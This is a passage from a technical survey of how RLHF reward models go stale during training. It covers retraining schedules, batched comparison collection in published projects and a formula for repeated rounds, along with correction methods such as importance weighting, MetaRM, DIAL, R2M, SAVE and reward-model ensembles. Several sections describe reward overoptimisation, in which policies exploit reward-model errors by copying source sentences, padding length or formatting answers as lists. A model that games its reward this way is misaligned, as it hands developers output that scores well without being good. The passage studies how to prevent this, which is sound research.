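The errors of both reward models now affect the policy. If r₁ scored a completion 0.5 too high and β is 0.05, that error multiplied the completion's odds by about 22,000 in the first round. This factor remains even if r₂ scores the completion correctly, and would be removed only if r₂ scored it 0.5 too low. The logged KL divergence restarts from zero when the reference changes, so it no longer measures how far the policy is from the SFT model.

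### Retraining during a PPO run

Ziegler and colleagues went further than most later developers and updated the reward model during PPO itself, with one initial training and 19 retrainings. A schedule set how many labels they needed before the policy wrote its n-th completion:

labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels before PPO, N is the final number, and 2,000,000 is the number of completions in the run. If N₀ were 10,000 and N were 60,000, the schedule would require 47,500 labels by the halfway point. The retrainings were evenly spaced by number of labels, so about half of them fell in the first 29% of the run.

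For comparison, the researchers trained "offline" policies with the same number of labels, all on completions from the starting language model. Labelers then chose between the results:

| Task | Labels | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
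| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh comparisons made no clear difference on the two style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because these tasks need very little data. Policies trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well, so the reward model had little left to learn from new samples.

On summaries, labelers preferred the online policy, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The preference rate for Reddit summaries is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table of results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With 1,024 posts, the standard error of either figure is about 1.5 percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. The researchers consider those differences the largest source of variance but could not afford to measure them with human labels. They also describe the human comparisons of summaries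 as noisy, and point out that the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Online collection also gave higher average scores on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. The average on news was 28.7 with online collection and 25.6 with offline collection, but on Reddit the averages were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.1. The researchers warn that even the gap on news could be largely noise.

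### From continuous collection to batches

The difficulty of running all this at once led Ziegler and colleagues to recommend working in batches, with a frozen reward model in each. Stiennon and colleagues did so through four generations of reward models, each trained on all the labels collected so far. Adding up the label counts in their appendix shows how slowly PPO text entered the data:

| Generation | Comparisons, approximately | Share with at least one summary from a PPO policy |
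|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0% |
| 2 | 41,900 | 0% |
| 3 | 47,100 | 6% |
| 4 | 64,700 | 23% |

The first generation of the reward model was trained only on summaries written by people and by a supervised model. Nearly half of the comparisons added for the fourth generation paired two summaries from the same PPO policy. These pairs are especially useful because the reward model has to rank completions from a single policy during PPO.

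Each PPO run started from a supervised model instead of an earlier PPO policy. The policy trained against the first reward model ended 1.8 nats from its starting point with β at 0.35, while the final policies ended 14 to 18 nats away with β at 0.05. These figures don't show how much the fresh comparisons helped, because the researchers also improved the hyperparameters and cleaned the data in the meantime. They chose which policies to sample from without a systematic plan.

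For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new policies. They cite this regular updating as a difference between their work and InstructGPT. The weekly rounds produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, adding to 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from a system that used best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. They wanted high-scoring answers from the new policies because the reward model had little data in that range.

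They then tested whether the gain came from the kind of data or its amount. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on the same number, divided equally among the initial model, the best-of-16 system and the weekly policies. The two PPO runs had identical settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is stronger evidence than Ziegler and colleagues' comparison because it covers several snapshots of each run, though there was only one run of each kind. It shows that comparisons of better answers can be more useful than the same number of comparisons of the initial model's answers. The experiment can't separate the weekly policies' contribution from that of the best-of-16 system.

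The policies improved during PPO, but crowdworkers' preferences still did not match the updated reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the discrepancy to the change in the text the policy generated.

Meta used the same approach on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and training five successive versions of its chat model. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new version's text, so Meta gathered comparisons from the latest version before training the next. As a check, it also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and the developers suspect that the repeated updates helped. They don't report a run that kept an old reward model for comparison.

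Up to the fourth version, the developers used only rejection sampling, which here means fine-tuning the model on the answers that best-of-n sampling selects. They then ran PPO on the fine-tuned model.

The developers trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem, so old data can be useful for training the policy as well as the reward model.

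These projects made similar choices about data but differed in where PPO started:

| Project | Data for the reward model | PPO starts from | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | all comparisons so far | the current policy | original language model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | all comparisons so far | supervised model | the same supervised model |
| Bai and colleagues | all comparisons so far | initial model | initial model |
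| *Llama 2* | all comparisons so far and public datasets | model from rejection sampling | original policy |

### Repeated rounds in recent models

Recent accounts disagree about how common this practice is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers using RLHF in production keep updating the comparisons and reward models. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most RLHF pipelines still depend on comparisons collected in advance. Both could be right if companies with their own labelers keep collecting comparisons and most academic researchers do not, but neither source gives a count.

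*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new comparisons collected in each. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. The two answers in each comparison came from different models, and the prompts became more complex as the policy improved.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and detailed account. It covers 15 generations of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025. After finishing each version, Meta collected annotators' judgments and user conversations, trained reward models on them, and then trained the next version with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Meta removed some pairs in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that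 the reward model would not learn to rely on those features. It also trained a second reward model that takes both answers as input, and used it to evaluate policies but not to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests, by up to 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged. Few RLHF experiments measure real behaviour as these tests did. But engagement is not the same as answer quality, and Meta changed much more than the reward model between versions. The results show that a company can sustain many rounds, but not how much worse the models would have been with an old reward model.

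Other developers collect no new comparisons. *Rufus-Air* used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues had published. The policy generated new answers throughout training, but no labeler judged them, so there were no new labels for correcting the reward model's errors on those answers.

### A formula for k rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for the gold score to repeated rounds. They assume that the fitted constants α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d, the square roots of the KL divergence, add up. If k rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and raises the gold score by (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k gains gives:

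R_k(d) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The only new term is β × d × log k. In the earlier example, α is 1 and β is 0.40. At a KL divergence of 100 nats, d is 10, and the gold score is 0.79 with one round, 3.56 with two and 6.33 with four. According to the formula, a policy well past its peak after one round would still be improving if the developers had split the same distance into four rounds.

To find the new peak, set the slope to zero:

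α − β log d − β + β log k = 0, so d = k × exp(α/β − 1)

The gold score there is k × β × exp(α/β − 1). The peak is therefore k times as far away and k times as high as with one round, and the KL divergence at the peak is k² times as large:

| Rounds | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 80 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 321 | 7.2 |
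| 10 | 44.8 | 2,009 | 17.9 |

This can't continue for large k. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so the last row would put the average completion almost 18 standard deviations above the starting average. The formula also fails when the total distance is fixed and the number of rounds is large enough. If the starting policy's gold scores are normally distributed, no policy can raise the average by more than √(2 × KL), even with a perfect reward model. At 100 nats the limit is 14.1, and the formula exceeds it from 29 rounds onwards.

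The formula fails because dividing the same distance into more rounds makes each round shorter. Every round then uses the start of the original curve, where the slope is infinite and the formula is known to be wrong. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance per round, but they did not determine that minimum.

The two assumptions are also doubtful for small k. Later comparisons may be harder for a reward model to learn from, which would change α and β. The distances add up fully only if every round moves the policy in the same direction, but a round that corrects an earlier mistake moves it partly back. If developers restart from the SFT model each time, as Stiennon and colleagues did, the rounds cover much of the same distance again, so the formula doesn't describe them. The formula is useful more as an argument for several short rounds over one long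 one than as an estimate of the benefit.

### Controlled studies of repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choices about data and restarts separately. They ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 70-million-parameter reward model. In place of labelers, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored answers to 1,000 prompts per round. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

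Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as much data as one trained on a single round, which may explain part of its advantage. Training only on the latest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still did much better than the first round. Together with Bai and colleagues' experiment on equal-sized datasets, this is good evidence that fresh comparisons help even when they do not increase the total.

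The benefit was largest when the policy had moved far. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, the level at which a policy has lost all its gains. The fourth round's score stayed positive regardless of which comparisons the researchers kept.

Averaging either the scores or the parameters of reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the newest reward model alone. With a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

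Restarting the policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round had a new reward model. The researchers attribute this partly to falling entropy. A policy that nearly always writes the same kind of answer rarely samples a better one for PPO to reinforce.

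One compromise started each round from a weighted average of the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved from round to round but remained worse than those from restarting, and the most overoptimized runs did not recover. A better reward model therefore does not necessarily repair a policy damaged by a worse one. Developers who want to continue from an earlier policy should choose a snapshot from before its quality fell.

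The gains shrank after three rounds, whereas the formula for k rounds predicts a peak that keeps rising in proportion to k. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setting. Wolf and colleagues also point out that the cycle may never converge. The convergence proof they considered requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's text, and PPO does not guarantee this.

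These models were small, were trained with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), and moved much further from their initial policy than most developers would allow. The results are better evidence of which choices are safer than of how many rounds a large model needs.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested much more frequent updates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the labelers with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared collecting all the data in advance, retraining the reward model and policy from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, and adjusting both after every 64.

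Updating after every 64 comparisons avoids repeated training from scratch, but earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Changing the training signal prevented this. For each answer in a pair, the signal is the reward model's predicted probability that the answer wins, minus one half, plus a small positive constant. The penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy.

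The full method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. This tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh data, the new training signal and the choice of answers, so fresh data alone may save much less. The thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

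The simulated labelers also answered immediately and made no careless mistakes. This removed most of the difficulties that had led Ziegler and colleagues to give up continuous collection.

### Labelling delay and expense

Collecting comparisons from human labellers can take longer than PPO. For the 70-billion-parameter *Llama 2* model, each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds, and the developers ran 200 to 400 iterations, or about 18 to 37 hours in total. New comparisons arrived in weekly batches. More frequent rounds therefore require faster labelling or smaller batches.

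Faster labelling makes quality harder to control. The company that labelled data for Ziegler and colleagues mixed test questions with known answers into the real work. The test questions used samples from the starting policy, so they became easier to recognise as the current policy changed. Finding reliable workers also meant asking extra questions and discarding answers. The researchers note that in a short run this can cost more than the labels they use.

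Rounds are comparable only if labelers keep the same standards. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate answers from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as labelers got used to the new policy's answers. Choosing between answers doesn't require a fixed scale, but labelers' criteria can still change. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches. The preference rate stayed roughly constant. This check can reveal a change in labelers' judgment, but not an error they make in every round.

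### Labeler errors that survive every round

The summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment contained such an error. The online policy trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. On Reddit, labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons, and preferred the post's first three sentences to the human-written summary in 97%.

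Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The researchers suspect that some labelers therefore used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Each new set of labels then trained the reward model to favour copying again. Collecting more comparisons can't fix this problem by itself, but the detailed instructions and regular feedback that Stiennon and colleagues later gave labelers do address it.

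Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The question crowdworkers were asked also caused a problem. In conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, they chose the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. The reward model was therefore trained on examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. More comparisons of the same kind would not have added such replies, so the researchers planned to ask for the best response instead.

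### Completions that are too alike to compare

PPO usually makes a policy's output less varied, so two samples from a late policy may differ only in wording. In *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that labelers rated as negligibly different or were unsure about grew as the model improved. On its own test set, the helpfulness reward model chose the answer labelers preferred in 80.7% of pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible.

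Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the initial model, 70% on those from the best-of-16 system and 67% on those from the weekly policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, and the reward model had trained on data from all three sources, so the decline is not simply a sign of staleness.

Close pairs need many more labels than pairs with a clear favourite. If 75% of people would prefer one answer to the other, about 12 labels bring the standard error down to 12.5 percentage points, half the distance between 75% and 50%. If only 55% would prefer it, half the distance is 2.5 points, and bringing the standard error down that far takes about 400 labels.

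Developers therefore often compare answers from different sources. Bai and colleagues used several snapshots and policies from different rounds at once. For *Llama 2*, Meta used two model variants with different sampling temperatures, and included the previous version so that the same labels would also show whether the new one was better. These pairs are easier to judge, but their answers may differ in ways that two answers from the current policy do not. A reward model trained only on such pairs could learn to recognise the better model without learning to rank two answers from the same one, which PPO needs. Including some pairs from a single policy, as Stiennon and colleagues did, reduces that risk, but the labels for those pairs are less certain.

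## Correcting the reward model without new human labels

Collecting new human comparisons takes time and money, so researchers have also tried to correct a stale reward model using the judgments they already have. Some methods reweight the old comparisons, some use a model to label the policy's new completions, and others keep the reward model frozen but lower its score wherever it may be wrong.

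These methods add no human judgments of new kinds of text. In the earlier length example, labelers compared answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. These methods can reduce the random errors in a reward model trained on those comparisons, or limit how much its scores influence the policy. They can't provide human preferences about 400-token answers, because labelers didn't compare any.

### Weighting the old comparisons

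Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model with importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. They use comparisons of the starting policy's completions to estimate the reward model's loss on the current policy's completions.

If completions A and B come from a policy π, the probability of a particular labelled comparison is:

P(x) × π(A | x) × π(B | x) × P(choice | x, A, B)

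A change of policy does not affect the prompts or the way labelers judge a given pair. Dividing this probability under the current policy by the same probability under the starting policy therefore cancels the two outer factors and leaves the importance weight:

w = [π_θ(A | x) × π_θ(B | x)] / [π_ref(A | x) × π_ref(B | x)]

Multiplying each old comparison's loss by w gives, on average, the loss on the current policy's text:

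L(φ; π_θ) = average over the old comparisons of w × loss(φ)

The logarithm of w is the sum of the two completions' log-ratios. If these are 2.0 and −1.0, w is about 2.7, so the comparison counts 2.7 times as much as before.

The formula requires the starting policy to give every completion some probability, which a language model does. But a finite dataset contains almost none of the completions that the starting policy rarely writes, and weighting can't supply them. In the length example, putting all the weight on comparisons between 100 and 150 tokens lowers the best-fitting bonus from 0.02 to 0.015 per token, but answers of 200 to 400 tokens need a penalty of about 0.018.

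Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If both completions have a log-ratio of 6, w is about 163,000, and one comparison can outweigh the rest of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight. If that weight grows tenfold, keeping the same bound takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons.

### Retraining in stages

In principle, the reward model should change after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it only occasionally:

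1. Train the reward model on the old comparisons with equal weights, and run PPO for 100,000 completions.
2. Calculate the weights for the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
3. Make the new policy the reference policy for the KL penalty, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it.
4. Reset the value function and the optimiser's stored state, which reflect the old reward model.
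5. Run PPO for another 100,000 completions, and repeat from step 2 if another stage is wanted.

Retraining more often gave worse results. The researchers suspect the cause is the reset value function, whose loss is high for roughly the first 20,000 completions of a stage.

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs of completions from the starting policy. It also compared the final policies' answers with the reference answers in the dataset. These are the win rates:

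| Policy and task | One stage, ordinary method | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (GRPO) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows come from single runs. Ordinary PPO and the three-stage method both used 300,000 completions, so the gain on summaries is not just a result of longer training. The largest gain, for the 2.8B policy, may be misleading because that policy's PPO baseline was worse than the 1B policy's. The gains on chat were only three or four points.

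In a repeat of the summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. Total training time on the 1B model rose by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

### Why the staged method works

The importance weights probably explain little of this improvement. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in the language model experiments:

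weight used = [w / (0.9 + 0.1 × w)]^0.001

| Logarithm of w | Weight used |
|---|---|
| −100 | 0.905 |
| −10 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.002 |

With an exponent of 0.001, a comparison that the full weights would practically delete keeps 90% of its influence, so the retrained reward model fits almost the same objective as the original. Ackermann and colleagues describe this exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean over tokens. For two completions of 106 tokens each, a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, so their weights are even flatter than that. Their proof that the method finds the best parameters with unlimited data covers the full weights, not the flattened ones.

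Stronger weighting didn't help either. With a slightly different 1B model and no other adjustment to the weights, the win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, a comparison with a log-weight of −100 keeps only 5% of its influence.

An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, points to the moved reference policy instead. Each result comes from one run with the 1B model:

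| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the reference policy moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained by the two-stage method. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. Using three stages added another 3.1 points, but with one run of each kind it is hard to say how much came from retraining the reward model.

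Moving the reference policy weakens the KL penalty because the rewards of successive stages add up, as they do in repeated rounds of fresh comparisons. If each stage reaches its optimum, three stages with the same reward model end at the same policy as one stage with β divided by three.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested whether lowering β in ordinary PPO was enough. Lowering it improved the gold score, and 0.03 was better than the default of 0.05, but no value matched the staged method. They hadn't tuned β for the staged method, so its better result didn't come from tuning. Real runs stop short of the optimum, which may be why several short moves work better than one long move with a weaker penalty.

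Retraining may also help by averaging out some of the reward model's random errors, an effect that has little to do with the weights. Three stages with different reward models together have the same target policy as one stage that uses the average of the three at β/3. If retraining changes some of the random errors, they partly cancel in that average. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would test this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

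Ackermann and colleagues tested the full weights, without flattening, on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. The policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. Full weights are much harder to use for a completion of 100 tokens, which has far more possible variations.

The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every completion in the dataset. That is a problem for datasets that mix text from people and several policies, as many human comparison datasets do.

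### Spreading out the scores of new completions

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, use new completions without labelling them. They noticed that the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt moved closer together as PPO continued, and they took this as a loss of its ability to distinguish answers. Their method trains the reward model to fit the old comparisons while also separating the policy's new answers. For k answers to one prompt, it measures the separation as:

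J = (2/k²) × sum over all pairs of σ(|score difference|)

Each training step first temporarily changes the reward model's parameters to increase J. It then computes the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on old comparisons at these temporary parameters and uses it to update the original parameters. Roughly, this favours parameters for which a better fit to the old comparisons also spreads out the new scores.

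The separation term does not indicate which answer is better. If two answers score 1 and 3, J is 0.44 regardless of which answer has the higher score. Similar scores may also be correct when the policy's answers have become more alike.

The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, with several rounds of PPO and no new human comparisons. People compared the answers to 100 prompts with the SFT model's answers:

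| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 69% |

These are win rates, with ties counted separately. The early gains are large, but the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the small declines in the last rounds could be noise. In the fourth round of dialogue training, however, the reward kept rising while the text's perplexity, a measure of how predictable it is, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues concluded that the reward might no longer be reliable.

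The best round of *MetaRM* also beat ordinary PPO. On summaries, people preferred it in 54% of comparisons and preferred PPO in 27%. But *MetaRM* had extra rounds of PPO, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward model.

### Matching old and new text inside the reward model

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled text from another. DIAL adds a second output, the critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to use the network's hidden states to predict which domain a text came from, and the rest of the network learns to make this harder. The scoring head learns from the labelled comparisons. If training gives the two domains similar hidden states, a scoring rule learned in one may also work in the other.

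This helps only if the features that make an answer good are the same in both domains. Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Averaging their separate test results gives:

| Transfer | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean text to noisy internet text | 67% | 70% | 73% |
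| Ten labelled safety examples to a large dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as new labels when the new text was a translation, which leaves the substance of an answer unchanged. On full essays it fell far short of new labels, and two simpler methods did about as well as DIAL. None of these tests involved a policy changing during PPO. A policy that exploits the reward model is a harder case, because its text may share the features of good answers without being good. Making old and new hidden states alike could then hide the difference between this text and good answers.

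### Letting the reward model label new completions

Other methods create labels for the policy's new completions. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented one from 2024, in which the policy writes ten answers to each prompt and another model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four answers, the method treats an answer from that group as better than one from another group, although the answer a policy gives most often is not necessarily its best. The resulting policy won 57.1% of comparisons on summaries, below PPO's 62.9%, but its results varied widely between seeds.

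R2M (Huang et al., January 2026) uses the reward model's own scores as labels. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and trains the reward model to score the first higher than the second. An additional loss encourages the scores of answers to the same prompt to differ.

The reward model also receives the policy's last-layer hidden states for each answer. An attention module selects information from them and combines it with the reward model's own hidden state at the end of the answer. At the start of training, the combination uses only the reward model's state, and the policy's share then grows. The optimiser updates the attention module and scoring head but leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. Because the score depends on the policy's hidden states, two policies can receive different scores for the same text.

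Huang and colleagues trained with GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), not PPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, where a language model acts as judge. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with RLOO:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Scoring head updated with its own labels | 31.0% |
| Hidden states added, without training | 24.4% |
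| Hidden states replaced with random noise | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The policy's hidden states seem to help once the reward model has learned to use them. On summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but updating only the scoring head lowered it to 66.9%, so self-labelling alone is unreliable. Updating only the scoring head is also a better control than the noise, which made the policy worse than the frozen reward model did.

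*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a more selective version called SAVE. It adds a value head that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to each prompt. SAVE treats answers that score above the prediction as good and those that score below it as bad, but ignores answers whose scores are close to it. The required distance from the prediction shrinks during training. The reward model then learns to score good answers further above the prediction and bad ones further below it.

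SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Continuing to train on old comparisons gave 76.4%, and using SAVE with a frozen policy gave 76.5%. The changing policy may therefore provide useful examples, but the differences are small. The benchmarks also contain fixed text, so they don't measure accuracy on what the policy writes now.

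With the Qwen3 policy, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 51.7% for ordinary GRPO, 52.0% for R2M and 53.3% for SAVE. Training a fresh policy against SAVE's finished reward model gave 54.2%. With a smaller Qwen2.5 policy, SAVE also raised the length-controlled rate, but the raw win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.6% when the policy and reward model trained together. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO and similar algorithms that have no value function, and they used a language model as the judge.

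R2M and SAVE can both strengthen an existing mistake. In the length example, the reward model scores a 300-token answer at 4 and a 400-token answer at 6, although the shorter one is better. R2M would label the 400-token answer as preferred. SAVE, with a predicted average of 5, would label the 400-token answer good and the 300-token answer bad. Training on either method's labels would push the reward model further towards the wrong ranking.

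### Combining several reward models

Developers can use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several frozen reward models, instead of changing the reward model during training. If each model makes different mistakes, the policy has to find text that most of them overrate to get an undeservedly high score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models at each size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about which answer was best. When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Disagreement also increased as RLHF changed the policy.

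Taking the median or minimum of scores from different reward models requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

They also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises disagreement:

| Five scores for an answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
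|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.45 |

Averaging the reward models' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and using models with different pretraining mattered more than the choice of method. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the largest single reward models produced an average win rate of 85.3% against the SFT model. Ensembles of five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised it to 87.3%, and ensembles of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Ensembles with different pretraining also did best in PPO, although the true score still fell in some runs with the smallest models.

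These scores came from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have shared the ensemble's errors. Evaluating the PPO results with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. With the ensemble as the reward, the share of helpful answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the comparison data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

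Suppose five reward models learn length bonuses of 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 per token. For a 400-token answer, their mean score is 6.0 and the standard deviation is 0.42. Subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty leaves a score of 5.58, although the answer's true quality is −3. With more comparisons of short answers, all five bonuses would approach 0.02, and the penalty would shrink but the error would remain.

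*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. If the errors of an ensemble's n reward models are independent and average zero, the loss they cause falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the models share a bias, a larger ensemble converges to the policy that is optimal under their biased average reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a group of language models as evaluators and found a similar limit. The group gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

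Using five reward models means calculating five scores for every completion. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less compute because the members share one network and have separate scoring heads or small sets of additional parameters. Weight averaging combines several reward models into one network by averaging their parameters, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this work considered only reward models with the same pretraining, which are more likely to share errors.

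A single reward model can also provide an uncertainty estimate. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) mentions a method that uses a linear approximation to lower uncertain scores. Such an estimate can show where the old comparisons don't determine the score well, but it can't show that the model class is wrong.

Several reward models can also help find bad labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten on the same comparisons in different orders. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the answer the labeler had rejected. On the 500 validation pairs where the models disagreed most strongly with the human label, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 16% of the time. Reversing the labels in the 20% of training pairs with the lowest average score difference (chosen minus rejected) improved accuracy.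 This method can correct isolated mistakes, but if most labelers share a bias, the models will learn it and the method may reverse correct labels.

### Requirements, costs and evidence

| Method | What it needs besides old comparisons | Main extra cost | How researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged reweighting | starting policy's probabilities | 19% more training time with three stages | gold reward model, GPT-4.1 nano |
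| MetaRM | unlabelled new completions | reward model training and PPO in every round | people and GPT-4, 100 prompts |
| DIAL | unlabelled text from the new domain | a critic and training on the new text | labelled test sets |
| R2M | policy's hidden states | small updates throughout training | language models |
| SAVE | groups of new completions | reward model training throughout the run | benchmarks and a language model |
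| Ensemble of five | four more reward models | five scores per completion, more if pretraining differs | larger reward model and PaLM 2 |

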